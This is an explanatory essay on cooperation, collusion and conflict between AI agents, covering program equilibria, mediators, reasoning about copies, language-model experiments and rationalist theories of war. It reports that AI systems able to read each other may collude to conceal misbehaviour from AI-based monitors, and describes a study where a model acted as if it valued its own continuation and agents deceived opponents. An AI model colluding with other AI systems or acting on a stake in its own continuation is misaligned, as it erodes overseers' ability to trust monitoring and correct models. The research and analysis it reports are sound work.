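Today's AI agents are mostly neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read as a set of rules. Cooper and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to prove anything about what a large network will do. They prefer simulation partly because one can run a network without understanding it. They also suggest that the "program" might be a prompt, the written instructions given to a language model.

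Simulating an agent requires a copy of it or permission to query it, and the simulation is useful only if the agent behaves the same way in the real exchange. An agent that can tell the two apart can cooperate in the simulation and cheat in the real exchange. A prompt is easy to read, but a principal could publish one prompt and run the agent on another.

Duclaux and colleagues model programs that receive only partial information about each other. They show that if each side can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side, the only stable outcomes in which each side picks a single program are those of the ordinary game. In the parcel exchange, this means both sides defect. An agent can respond only to what it can see, so it cannot punish the other principal for a hidden change in their agent's behaviour.

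The economists Fershtman, Judd and Kalai reached a similar conclusion about contracts between owners and managers in 1991. They showed that contracts everyone can observe can support outcomes that are efficient for the owners. In the example of the two firms choosing how much to produce, ordinary profit-maximising agents each make 4 units and earn 16. If each made only 3, the margin would be 6 and each would earn 18. Both owners can achieve this by publishing the same contract, which tells the agent to make 3 units if the other firm's agent has this contract too, and 4 if it doesn't. If either owner chooses a different contract, the rival's agent makes 4 units and that owner can earn at most 16, so both keep to the contract.

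If the contracts are secret, an owner who expects the other firm to make 3 units can privately tell their agent to make 4.5, and earn 20.25 while the other firm earns 13.5. Both owners know this, so neither believes the other's announcement and both go back to making 4 units. Michael Katz found in 1991 that secret contracts generally do not work as commitments. Secrecy weakens the aggressive agents described earlier in the same way.

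Publishing an agent's instructions therefore isn't enough, because the other side also needs a reason to believe that the agent is running on them. A principal also may not want to reveal everything. The bicycle owner's instructions contain the figure of $40, and a buyer who read it would offer $41. Oesterheld makes the same point about trading programs, whose owners keep them secret because one trader's gain is largely another's loss. One remedy might be to publish only the part of the agent that handles delivery and keep the pricing part private.

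### Bad bargains can be stable too

Conditional programs can sustain almost any bargain, including very unfair ones. Tennenholtz proves that an outcome can be a program equilibrium if it gives each party at least as much as that party could secure if all the others tried to punish it. In the parcel exchange, an agent can guarantee itself 1 by defecting, so any outcome that gives both sides at least 1 can be a program equilibrium.

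AXRP gives an example in which one agent always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. With the payoffs above, the first gets 1.8 and the second gets 3.8. The first agent accepts this because the second's program will always defect against anyone who refuses the arrangement, which would leave the first with 1. The same threat would still work if the second agent cooperated only a third of the time. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because if one side submits a program that always defects, the other can do no better than to defect as well.

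Conditional commitments therefore help agents keep to a bargain but don't help them choose one. A principal might try to settle the matter by publishing a greedy program first, so that the other side must accept its terms or get a payoff of 1. If both sides try this with incompatible demands, both get 1. A later section discusses this danger, known as a commitment race.

A stable bargain can also harm outsiders. The owners who hold production down to 3 units do so at their customers' expense. Something similar can happen without software when every shop in a town promises to match its competitors' prices. No shop can then win customers by cutting its price, because the others will match the cut automatically. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that economists have shown that such promises can make it best for every seller to charge the monopoly price.

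Duclaux and colleagues see the risk of collusion as the main reason to study cooperation between agents that can read each other. Some safety methods rely on one AI system to report another's misbehaviour, and two systems that can read each other may agree to keep quiet. In experiments with small formal programs, the researchers found that when programs could learn more about each other, more cooperation was stable and more of it survived as successful programs spread. People who want AI systems to check one another may therefore want to limit what the systems can find out about each other.

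### Changing the instructions so that nobody loses

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements, which let principals gain from conditional commitments without first agreeing on who should get what. The principals jointly change their agents' instructions so that no principal does worse than before, whatever the agents would have done under the old instructions.

Return to the haggle over the bicycle, where an agent that holds out against a reasonable one moves the price from $65 to $80 or $50, but two that hold out lose the sale. These are the gains in dollars, with the seller's first:

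| | Buyer's agent is reasonable | Buyer's agent holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's agent is reasonable** | 25, 25 | 10, 40 |
| **Seller's agent holds out** | 40, 10 | 0, 0 |

An owner who expects to get $80 would refuse to fix the price at $65 in advance, and so would a buyer who expects to pay $50. Suppose instead that they give both agents this instruction: "Bargain exactly as you would if failing to agree meant no sale. But if you do fail, complete the sale at $65." The outcome changes only if the agents fail to agree, and then each person gains $25 instead of nothing. Neither person has to predict how the bargaining will go or believe that the other's prediction is fair.

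*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) illustrates why it is useful to avoid predicting which equilibrium players will choose. Suppose someone can either let Alice and Bob play a game of chicken or give them $5 each. Which is better for them depends on how they would play chicken, and the game has several equilibria. But it is sometimes possible to show that one game turns out better than another no matter how the players would choose among the equilibria.

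The guarantee holds only if the agents bargain as they would have before the rule changed. An agent that took the new rule into account would always hold out, since the worst that could happen is now a sale at $65. The agents must therefore act on the old payoffs even though the real ones have changed. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explicitly states the underlying assumption that agents will play two games the same way if the games have the same structure and differ only in their labels. It is easier to instruct software to act on the old payoffs than to instruct a person, who would know that a failure no longer mattered.

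The principals could also spoil the arrangement. If the owner knows about the safety net before choosing an agent, the owner has a reason to choose a more stubborn one. The buyer then pays $65 for a bicycle they might have got for $50 without the arrangement.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds safe Pareto improvements into the programs through what it calls renegotiation. Each program works out what the two sides' original programs would have done. If the result would have been wasteful and both programs allow renegotiation, they move to an outcome that is better for both. How widely such schemes apply is still an open question, which *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) examines.

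### What language models do with each other's programs

Early attempts to put these ideas into practice went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Analysing the code was so difficult that the three best programs ignored it and played at random. In another tournament about a year later, many programs checked whether their opponent's code contained particular words, and Oesterheld recalls that the winner included those words but defected.

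Language models are much better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed several models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84 per cent of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a random string. This accuracy is good but falls well short of proof, and it is easier to predict how a program will act against an opponent that always cooperates than against one that is reading its code.

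The researchers then had copies of the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and before each new match the models could read the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. Some had instructions only to maximise their score, some also had to avoid deception, and some had to deceive where it helped. The deceivers often tried to exploit their opponents and sometimes used feints, but did not score much better than them. The honest models lost a few points to the others.

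The programs inspected their opponent's code mostly in the first match. After that, the models mainly adjusted to what happened in earlier matches. Their programs for the prisoner's dilemma became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat. Since each match had ten rounds, the models could have learned to cooperate without reading any code. The study is therefore better evidence that models can write and understand such programs than that transparency makes them cooperate.

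Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of honest models and populations of deceivers were both stable. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins meant for their opponent, the models that simply maximised their score always took over. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) developed a similar approach at about the same time. It has language models interpret each other's code approximately, and extends the approach to a task where agents forage for food.

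Glass uses strategies written in plain English instead of code. One player, the dictator, has a sum of 60 and can either split it equally with the other player or keep it all. Each extra unit of money is worth less than the last, so a dictator who shares loses only about a fifth as much value as the recipient gains. The dictator's decision can depend on the text of the recipient's strategy, and every strategy plays both roles against every other. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both texts and applied the dictator's strategy.

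The best of the nine strategies was to share with exactly those who would share in return. The worst was to always take, because only the unconditionally generous strategy would share with it. The unconditionally generous strategy came second from last, partly because some of the others refused to share with anyone who shared with takers. When two copies of the best strategy met, the instruction was circular, just as it is for two FairBots. The model's answer was that both should share, though taking would have been equally consistent.

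Plain English removes the problem of the extra space, since a language model can recognise the same rule in different words. But the model sometimes makes mistakes, and a cooperative agent may lose out because its strategy sounds selfish. Players in Glass's setup also couldn't cheat by publishing one strategy and following another, because the published text always determined what they did. One impartial model interpreted all the texts, whereas agents working for rivals would each have their own reader, and possibly private instructions.

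### Handing the decision to a mediator

If agents cannot read each other reliably, they may be able to trust a third party. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mediator that can act for any player who chooses to delegate to it. Everyone knows the mediator's plan in advance. In the parcel exchange, it could plan to cooperate for both sides if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of the delegating side if only one does.

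If the buyer and seller both delegate, each gets 3. If only the buyer delegates, the mediator defects for the buyer, and the seller gets at most 1. If only the seller delegates, the mediator defects for the seller, which is the seller's best move anyway. So the seller loses nothing by delegating, whatever the buyer does, and the same is true for the buyer, whatever the seller does.

The mediator replaces the conditional program, so nobody has to read a neural network. It only needs to know who has delegated to it, and because it takes the action itself, a secret instruction to cheat would have no effect. This works only if the mediator is able to take that action. For example, a company that holds both parcels can send them on together, but one that can only pass on messages cannot stop either side from posting an empty box.

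Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models in simple one-off dilemmas, and all six defected throughout. The researchers tried four remedies: repeated play, reputation, mediators, and contracts under which the players pay each other for particular actions. Mediators and contracts were the most effective. Cooperation based on repetition fell sharply when the models faced changing partners. The remedies worked even better in simulated populations where the more successful models spread, which suggests that their effect does not depend on the models being naive or kind.

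A mediator that only makes recommendations can be enough if the agents mainly need to coordinate. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, imagine two principals who must choose a message format for their agents. One format is worth 5 to the first principal and 3 to the second, and the other is worth 3 and 5. If they choose different formats, each loses 2. A mediator can toss a coin to pick a format and announce the result. Neither principal gains by ignoring the announcement, and each can expect 4. A recommendation isn't enough for the two cars that both want the motorway, because a car sent to the beachfront gets 2 if it obeys but 3 if it joins the other on the motorway. The mediator would have to drive the cars itself.

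Madmon and Tennenholtz want mediators to influence the design of agents as well as their actions, for example by deciding which tools an agent may use. In another of their examples, two principals bargain over a contract. Each can use a cheap model or an expensive one, and the second can also add a tool that looks up market prices. Both choose the cheap model, the second adds the tool, and each gets 3.90. If a platform bans the tool, their total gain rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the first principal gets all of the increase. The second principal's gain falls to 3.85, so it would have a reason to move to a platform without the ban.

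## Would similar agents cooperate without making an agreement?

Similar agents might cooperate without an agreement if each reasons that the other will decide as it does, but their similarity can also make them all cheat at once. Many principals will choose from the same few leading models, so a buyer's agent and a seller's agent may well be copies of one system with different instructions.

Suppose two such copies are about to exchange the bicycle and the money. Neither can read the other's code, no mediator is available, and they will never meet again. Each knows only that the other is its copy. As before, they get 3 each if both are honest and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

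The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that similar players can cooperate without an agreement. Two perfectly rational players in the same position must reach the same conclusion, so neither can defect alone. They can either both cooperate and get 3 each or both defect and get 1 each, and both prefer 3. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality and tested it on twenty friends, with the same payoffs in dollars. Each friend made a single choice, which applied against all nineteen others. Fourteen defected and won $43 each, while the six who cooperated won $15 each. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have won $57.

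Unlike Hofstadter's friends, two copies of a program that receive the same input have strong reason to believe that they will think alike.

### Three ways to reason about a copy

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma with higher stakes. A woman and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and both know that they reason the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

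Under causal decision theory, an agent compares what its possible actions would cause. Nothing the woman does in her room can affect what her twin does, and defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin chooses. So she defects, her twin does the same, and each leaves with $1,000.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. The woman therefore cooperates, because if she learned that she was going to cooperate, she could be almost certain that her twin would too and that she would be a millionaire.

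Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, also leads to cooperation, but for a different reason. An agent following it treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would be best. Two working calculators will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Likewise, the woman and her twin are computing the same function, so if its output is "cooperate", both of them cooperate.

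The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this dilemma is equivalent to an older puzzle, Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to leave the open one, and nothing if she didn't. The money in the open box corresponds to the $1,000 gained by defecting, and the contents of the closed box correspond to the value of the twin's cooperation. Someone who takes only the closed box can expect $990,000, and someone who takes both can expect $11,000.

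Causal theorists accept that people who take one box usually leave richer, but they reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. The money is in place before the agent chooses, so leaving the open box behind forfeits $1,000. They illustrate why a correlation is not enough with an imaginary lesion that causes both cancer and a love of smoking, in a world where smoking is harmless. Evidential reasoning seems to favour giving up smoking, even though that would not remove the lesion. Some defenders of evidential reasoning deny that it favours giving up. On the causal view, an agent that cooperates with a copy makes the same mistake of treating a correlation as a reason to act.

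Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the smoker should keep smoking, but deny that the cases are alike, because the lesion doesn't depend on how the smoker reasons, whereas the twin's choice comes from the same reasoning as the woman's. They also point out that a causal reasoner would gladly sign a binding promise to take one box if it came before the prediction, but would see no point in a binding promise not to smoke. They answer the objection that the predictor rewards irrationality by noting that it responds only to what people choose, and anyone can choose one box.

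Philosophers still disagree about what an agent should do once its copy is already running. A principal choosing which agent to send faces a different problem, because that choice can affect how the other side's agent behaves.

### How alike do the agents have to be?

Real agents are rarely exact copies in the same position. The seller's agent and the buyer's agent have different instructions, and language models choose their words partly at random. Let *p* be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice in the parcel exchange. An evidential reasoner then expects:

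- from cooperating, 3 if the other also cooperates and 0 if it doesn't, which comes to 3*p*;
- from defecting, 1 if the other also defects and 5 if it doesn't, which comes to *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*.

Cooperating is better when 3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, so *p* must exceed 5/7, or about 71 per cent. At 80 per cent, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8. At 60 per cent, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6. In the million-dollar version, a probability just above 50 per cent is enough to make cooperating better, because the possible gain from the twin's cooperation is much larger than the $1,000. A causal reasoner defects at any value of *p*, including 1.

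This calculation assumes that an agent that doesn't decide alike will do the opposite. Someone might instead assume that the other agent decides alike with probability *p* and otherwise defects, whatever the first agent does. Defecting is then worth 1 and cooperating 3*p*, so the threshold for cooperating falls to 1/3. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) found both assumptions in language models' reasoning about such games, the second more often.

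Kundu and colleagues also propose an equilibrium for similar agents, in which an agent considering a change of strategy assumes that the other will make the same change with some probability *b*. If *b* is 0, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If *b* is 1, the agents must choose whichever shared strategy is best for both. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium when *b* is above 1/2.

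How often two agents have agreed in the past is not a sound basis for estimating any of these probabilities. Two agents that each defect 95 per cent of the time, independently of each other, will agree in 90.5 per cent of cases, well above 5/7. Yet if one of them cooperates, the other still has only a 5 per cent chance of doing so, which gives cooperating an expected payoff of 0.15 and defecting 1.20. The decision depends on whether the other agent's choice would differ if one's own did, and a record of two agents that nearly always defect contains little information about that.

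### Should a principal want an agent that reasons this way?

If one firm owns both agents, they should cooperate, because the firm gets 6 in total if they do and 2 if they don't. If the agents have separate owners, whether they should cooperate depends on what each side can detect about the other's agent. If the buyer's agent cooperates with anything that seems to be its copy, the seller does best to send an agent that seems to be a copy but cheats. A line in the seller's agent's private instructions might be enough to make it cheat.

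Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* raises this difficulty with a tournament between one causal reasoner and 99 agents that cooperate for reasons like those above. Each agent plays the parcel game once with every other, and none can tell who is who. The 99 have good reason to cooperate, since almost every opponent thinks as they do. They earn 294 each, while the causal reasoner earns 495 by defecting. If the others could recognise it and defect against it, it would earn only 99 and they would earn 295 each.

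Other owners would notice the 495 and switch to lookalikes that always defect, since cheats spread when each pair of agents meets only once. When half the market has switched, the genuine copies still earn 1.5 per exchange by cooperating, compared with 1 if they all defected. Cooperation stops being worthwhile for them only once lookalikes make up two-thirds of the market.

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues propose a way for agents to cooperate without reading each other's code, which the schemes based on proof or simulation required. The agents need only a trustworthy number that reflects how differently they would make the decision at hand. A mediator might supply it, or the agents might be able to see that both came from the same code base.

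In the simplest example, each principal chooses a tolerance for their agent, which cooperates if the difference it sees between itself and the other agent is no greater than that tolerance. Each agent sees the gap between the two tolerances plus a random error between 0 and 1. The payoffs are those of the parcel game, except that a lone cheat gets 4. If both principals choose a tolerance of 1, their agents always cooperate and get 3 each. Suppose the buyer lowers their agent's tolerance to 0.9, hoping to cheat occasionally. The buyer's agent will then cheat 20 per cent of the time. But the seller's agent will see a difference above its own tolerance 10 per cent of the time, and will cheat in those cases. The buyer's expected payoff falls to 2.90, so the buyer does better to leave the tolerance at 1.

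The more an agent can gain by cheating alone, the sharper the signal has to be. If a lone cheat got 5, the same change would raise the buyer's payoff to 3.08, and the arrangement would no longer be an equilibrium. The same would be true if the buyer could cheat without affecting the signal, as with hidden instructions. There is also an equilibrium in which both principals choose a tolerance of 0 and their agents always defect.

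With the right signal of how similar they are, agents can sustain every outcome that they could by reading each other's code, including very lopsided ones. But the researchers prove that in games like this one, a signal that treats both sides alike and rates exact copies as most similar leads to equal payoffs in the best equilibrium. Roughly, this is because a principal who was getting less could submit a copy of the other side's agent. This removes much of the haggling over which outcome to settle on, at least when the two sides are in the same position, which a buyer and a seller with different limits usually aren't.

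Oesterheld and colleagues also trained pairs of small neural networks on a more complicated dilemma, in which full cooperation scored −1 and full defection −5. Networks that learned only the best reply to each other ended up defecting. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against its own copy and against randomly generated opponents, 26 of 28 pairs went on to reach a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average score over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks became less cooperative as they kept adapting to each other. The researchers also warn that the method could produce agents that cooperate with opponents too unlike themselves.

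### What models do when they think they face a copy

Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models a one-off prisoner's dilemma and a score for how similar the other player was to them. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often with the causal reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 per cent when the score was 80 per cent, and the model went back to defecting as the score rose further.

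The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs, but superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, which looks like the reasoning Hofstadter had in mind. However, when the researchers told five models that the score was based on coin tosses or die rolls, only two, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, treated it as noise. Even those two sometimes cooperated when the score reached 100 per cent. A dishonest principal could exploit this by making up a score.

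Letting the models judge similarity for themselves did not solve the problem. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the models gave such different answers that a score based on agreement led nearly all of them to defect. When they instead read each other's answers and reasoning, they judged themselves to be much more alike and recovered about 62 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation. The higher payoffs don't show that these judgments were correct, because two agents that both overestimate their similarity will still do well together. Either one would do badly if it cooperated with an agent that defects.

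The effect of telling a model that it faces a copy of itself also depends on wording. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play twenty rounds of a game in which each received 10 points per round and could put some in a common pot. Each point in the pot returned 0.8 points to each player, so contributing raised the pair's total but lowered the contributor's own. In some games, the researchers falsely told GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 that they were playing against themselves. This raised both models' contributions by about 3 points per round when they were instructed to be selfish, but lowered GPT-4o's by 2.3 points and Sonnet's by 0.4 when they were instructed to pursue the common good. After the researchers rephrased the prompts and stopped repeating the rules every round, all these differences shrank to about half a point or less.

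An agent may also cooperate with its copy because it values the copy, rather than because it predicts what the copy will do. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tried to separate the two motives. They put three models in a simulated economy where an agent had to earn credits to avoid being shut down, and gave them choices that also affected another agent. OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 often accepted its own shutdown so that its "continuation" could receive 10,000 credits. It almost never did so for its "fork", although the prompt described the two identically except for the label. Since the label did not change what either could do in return, Perrault and Wilder conclude that the model was acting as if it valued a continuation for its own sake.

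They then told the models that the simulation would run many times and that success meant a high average score. This gave any agent that expected its copies to choose as it did a good reason to treat them generously. But GPT Sol 5.6 and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 became more selfish. Only Claude Fable 5.1 began to favour its copies over other agents, which is what the prediction-based argument supports. Perrault and Wilder caution that current models' behaviour depends heavily on framing, so these results may not carry over to other settings.

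The two motives have very different consequences for a principal. An agent that cooperates because it predicts its copy will do the same is trying to get 3 for its principal instead of 1. An agent that values the copy's gains as much as its own might sell the buyer the bicycle for $41.

Models can answer questions about the theory correctly. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes DTBench, a test with 407 questions about situations that involve copies or accurate predictors. According to Epoch AI, Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of them correctly, whereas random guessing would score 40 per cent. Another 130 questions cover attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Kundu and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which more capable models tended to favour the answers that evidential decision theory recommends.

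Training could instead lead similar agents to defect. Suppose a developer has many copies of a model play the parcel game against each other and reinforces whichever answers score above average. If half of them cooperate, the cooperators average 1.5 and the defectors 3, so training strengthens defection until every copy defects and gets 1. Researchers who trained the model Kimi K2.6 on dilemmas of this kind found that it became 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory, even in abstract discussion. Their set-up was much simpler than commercial training, where the same pressure may be weaker.

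### Choosing alike and choosing well

Similarity makes agents' choices correlate, whether or not those choices are cooperative. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other, so they could have made an agreement. They were also as similar as Hofstadter's argument for cooperation requires. But they all settled on the same strategy, then all defected at the same time and ruined their own scores.

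Agents also behaved alike in other tasks. In an early version of one experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same moment gave their code branches the same name. In another experiment, agents that had to share a limited job queue without talking to each other all tried to get ahead by checking it up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Checking often might have helped an agent if the others had not done the same.

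Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured when this similarity helps. They asked people and 16 language models to name something, such as a letter or a city, and rewarded them for either matching a partner's answer or differing from it. When the reward was for matching, two copies of a model agreed 72 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for two people. When it was for differing, the copies still agreed 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the people. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed what it wrote about the partner but had little effect on the results.

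The two cars that both want the motorway need to take different routes. If they are superrational copies that cannot communicate, their best strategy is for each to take the motorway with 80 per cent probability. This raises their average from 3 to 3.2, well short of what a shared coin toss would give them. Even this gain requires the copies to randomise independently, which language models do poorly. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, models avoided each other more often when told to write a long list of answers and pick one at random.

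Employers could face a similar problem. Ballestero and colleagues give an example in which two firms use AI agents to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. If one agent concentrates on CVs and the other on reference letters, 73 per cent of each firm's recruits are highly productive. If both read the same documents, they make the same mistakes and the figure falls to 69 per cent.

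Different models are less alike, and the pattern is weaker between them but persists. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Ballestero and colleagues, 2026) covers all 276 pairings of 23 models, including each model with itself, and finds that models cooperate more when they represent information internally in similar ways. In one of its games, a player guesses a partner's secret word from a hint. Thinking alike helps in this game and neither player has any reason to cheat, so a high score is weak evidence of how the pair would behave in a dilemma. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that different models now compete in similar ways, while cooperation still varies between developers and model generations.

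Agents can also start to act alike by seeing each other's choices. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), Giordano De Marzo and colleagues gave every agent in a group one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority. Most models still tended to choose the more popular option, so a small lead could grow until the whole group agreed.

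Larger groups could reach agreement when this pull was stronger. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports limits of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of 1,000 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, the largest size tested, still reached agreement. All of these models are now old, and the more capable ones generally reached agreement in larger groups.

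De Marzo warns that individually well-aligned agents could settle into a bad collective state through conformity alone. In a market where agents can see how others behave, conformity could entrench either honest dealing or cheating, depending on which was more common at the start. Agents with money at stake might conform less than De Marzo's, which had nothing to lose by following the majority.

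## Why would capable agents fight when a deal would leave both better off?

Capable agents may fight because they disagree about who would win, or because neither can trust the other to keep a deal once circumstances change. Both can happen even if each agent reasons well and serves its principal faithfully.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states go to war when war is so costly. Suppose two sides, A and B, both want a strip of land worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A would win with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 10. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a fight, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A more than 50 and less than 70 is better for both than fighting. If A gets 60 and B gets 40, each side is 10 better off.

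A deal saves the 20 that the fight would destroy, so both sides can gain from bargaining however strong A is. This holds as long as neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Sides that dislike risk would accept an even wider range of deals.

The same arithmetic applies to lawsuits, with legal fees as the cost of fighting. Two firms' agents in a contract dispute should usually be able to settle if they take those fees into account. But if each agent's reward depends only on how much it wins, and not on the fees, A's agent will insist on at least 60 and B's on at least 40, which leaves only one possible settlement. Fearon notes a similar problem with leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. He sets it aside to ask why even a side that takes all the losses into account might fight.

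### Why not just ask?

Suppose two agents can either divide 100 or fight over it. If they fight, the winner takes the full 100, but each side loses 10 in the fight. If each has private reasons to think that it would win with probability 0.65, each expects 65 − 10 = 55 from fighting. Together they demand at least 110, so no deal is possible.

If two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1, at least one side is wrong. If they shared everything they knew, they should agree on each side's chances, and a deal would become possible again. So Fearon argues that a lack of information explains a war only if something also stops the two sides from sharing what they know.

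One obstacle is that each side gains by exaggerating. In the earlier case, both know that A would win with probability 0.6. Suppose now that A doesn't know how much a fight would cost B, only that there is a 40 per cent chance it would be 10 and a 60 per cent chance it would be 30. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights. B will accept a demand of 70 whatever its costs, but will accept a demand of 90 only if its costs are high. Demanding 90 is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 to A, so A does better by demanding 90, despite the 40 per cent risk of a fight.

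B could announce that it would lose little by fighting. But it would say the same if it stood to lose a lot, so A learns nothing. To be believed, B would have to do something it would avoid if it stood to lose a lot, such as mobilising its army, and mobilising can itself bring war closer. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect.

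AI agents might be able to prove such claims, not just make them. An agent could let the other side inspect its principal's accounts or read the agent's instructions. This would often prevent a lawsuit, since a firm with a strong case usually wants the other side to know it.

Proof is less useful when the information loses its value once shared. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia greatly underestimated Japan's army. Japan was willing to compromise and might have got a better offer by correcting the mistake, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A company whose agent has found a flaw in a rival's software has the same problem, because the rival will fix the flaw as soon as it finds out.

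Two agents might avoid a fight by letting a trusted third party estimate each side's odds of winning, as Clifton (2020) suggests in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems. A program in that role could examine both sides' secrets, report a single number and then delete everything else. The two sides would still have to agree on which program to trust, and each would prefer one that favoured it.

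If the information stays private, a peaceful settlement may be impossible. Clifton cites a 2011 result by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, who studied cases where either side can walk away from a proposed settlement. The settlement must offer each side at least what it would expect from a fight if it were as strong as it could be. There is enough to offer both sides that much only if fighting is costly enough. In the example above, where each side might have good grounds for expecting 55, the costs would have to rise from 10 each to at least 15 each.

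AI may also make the odds harder to judge. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a conflict between AI systems and people, but some of his points also apply to rival agents. AI systems' abilities are hard to measure, and a benchmark score doesn't translate into a chance of winning a fight. Both sides would have few similar past conflicts to learn from. They may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence, although this should be less of a problem if both use the same AI model.

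Even perfect information would not prevent every fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After a few years of fighting, each side usually knows a great deal about the other. In 1939, Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims, because it concluded that no concession it could accept would satisfy him.

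### When one side is about to get stronger

A deal that both sides like today may be impossible if one of them will soon have a reason to break it. Suppose agents A and B have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. The winner of a fight this year would take both amounts, but fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 10. A would win with probability 0.6, so A can expect 120 − 10 = 110 and B can expect 80 − 10 = 70. But B is about to get much stronger, and by next year A's chance of winning will be only 0.1.

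A deal that gives A 120 and B 80 over the two years would be better for both than fighting now. B could let A have all 100 this year and promise another 20 next year. But by then A could expect only 10 − 10 = 0 from a fight, so B would have no reason to pay. A knows this, so it expects only 100 from peace and does better by attacking now, which gives it an expected 110.

In this example, A attacks if it expects its chance of winning next year to fall below 0.2. Neither side has misjudged the other, and B may never want to attack. Fearon stresses that the weakening side may attack just because it fears the peace terms it will later have to accept, even if it doesn't fear a later attack. German leaders had this worry about Russia's growing army in 1914, though Fearon doubts that the worry alone would have caused the war.

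Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power are behind several apparently different causes of war. A gradual shift is less dangerous, because the stronger side can make up for it with concessions along the way. AI may therefore raise the risk of conflict, because its abilities can improve quickly and sometimes suddenly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the argument to states racing to build superintelligence and concludes there is a significant risk that one will attack before another succeeds.

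B's agent could try to bind itself to pay the 20 by running on code that forces it to pay and letting A's agent read that code. But an agent's promise gives little assurance if its principal can replace the agent. If B is getting stronger because a better model is about to come out, B will probably have switched to that model by the time the payment is due. The commitment has to bind the principal or put the money out of the principal's reach. If B has 20 to spare, the simplest solution is to pay it now or place it in escrow.

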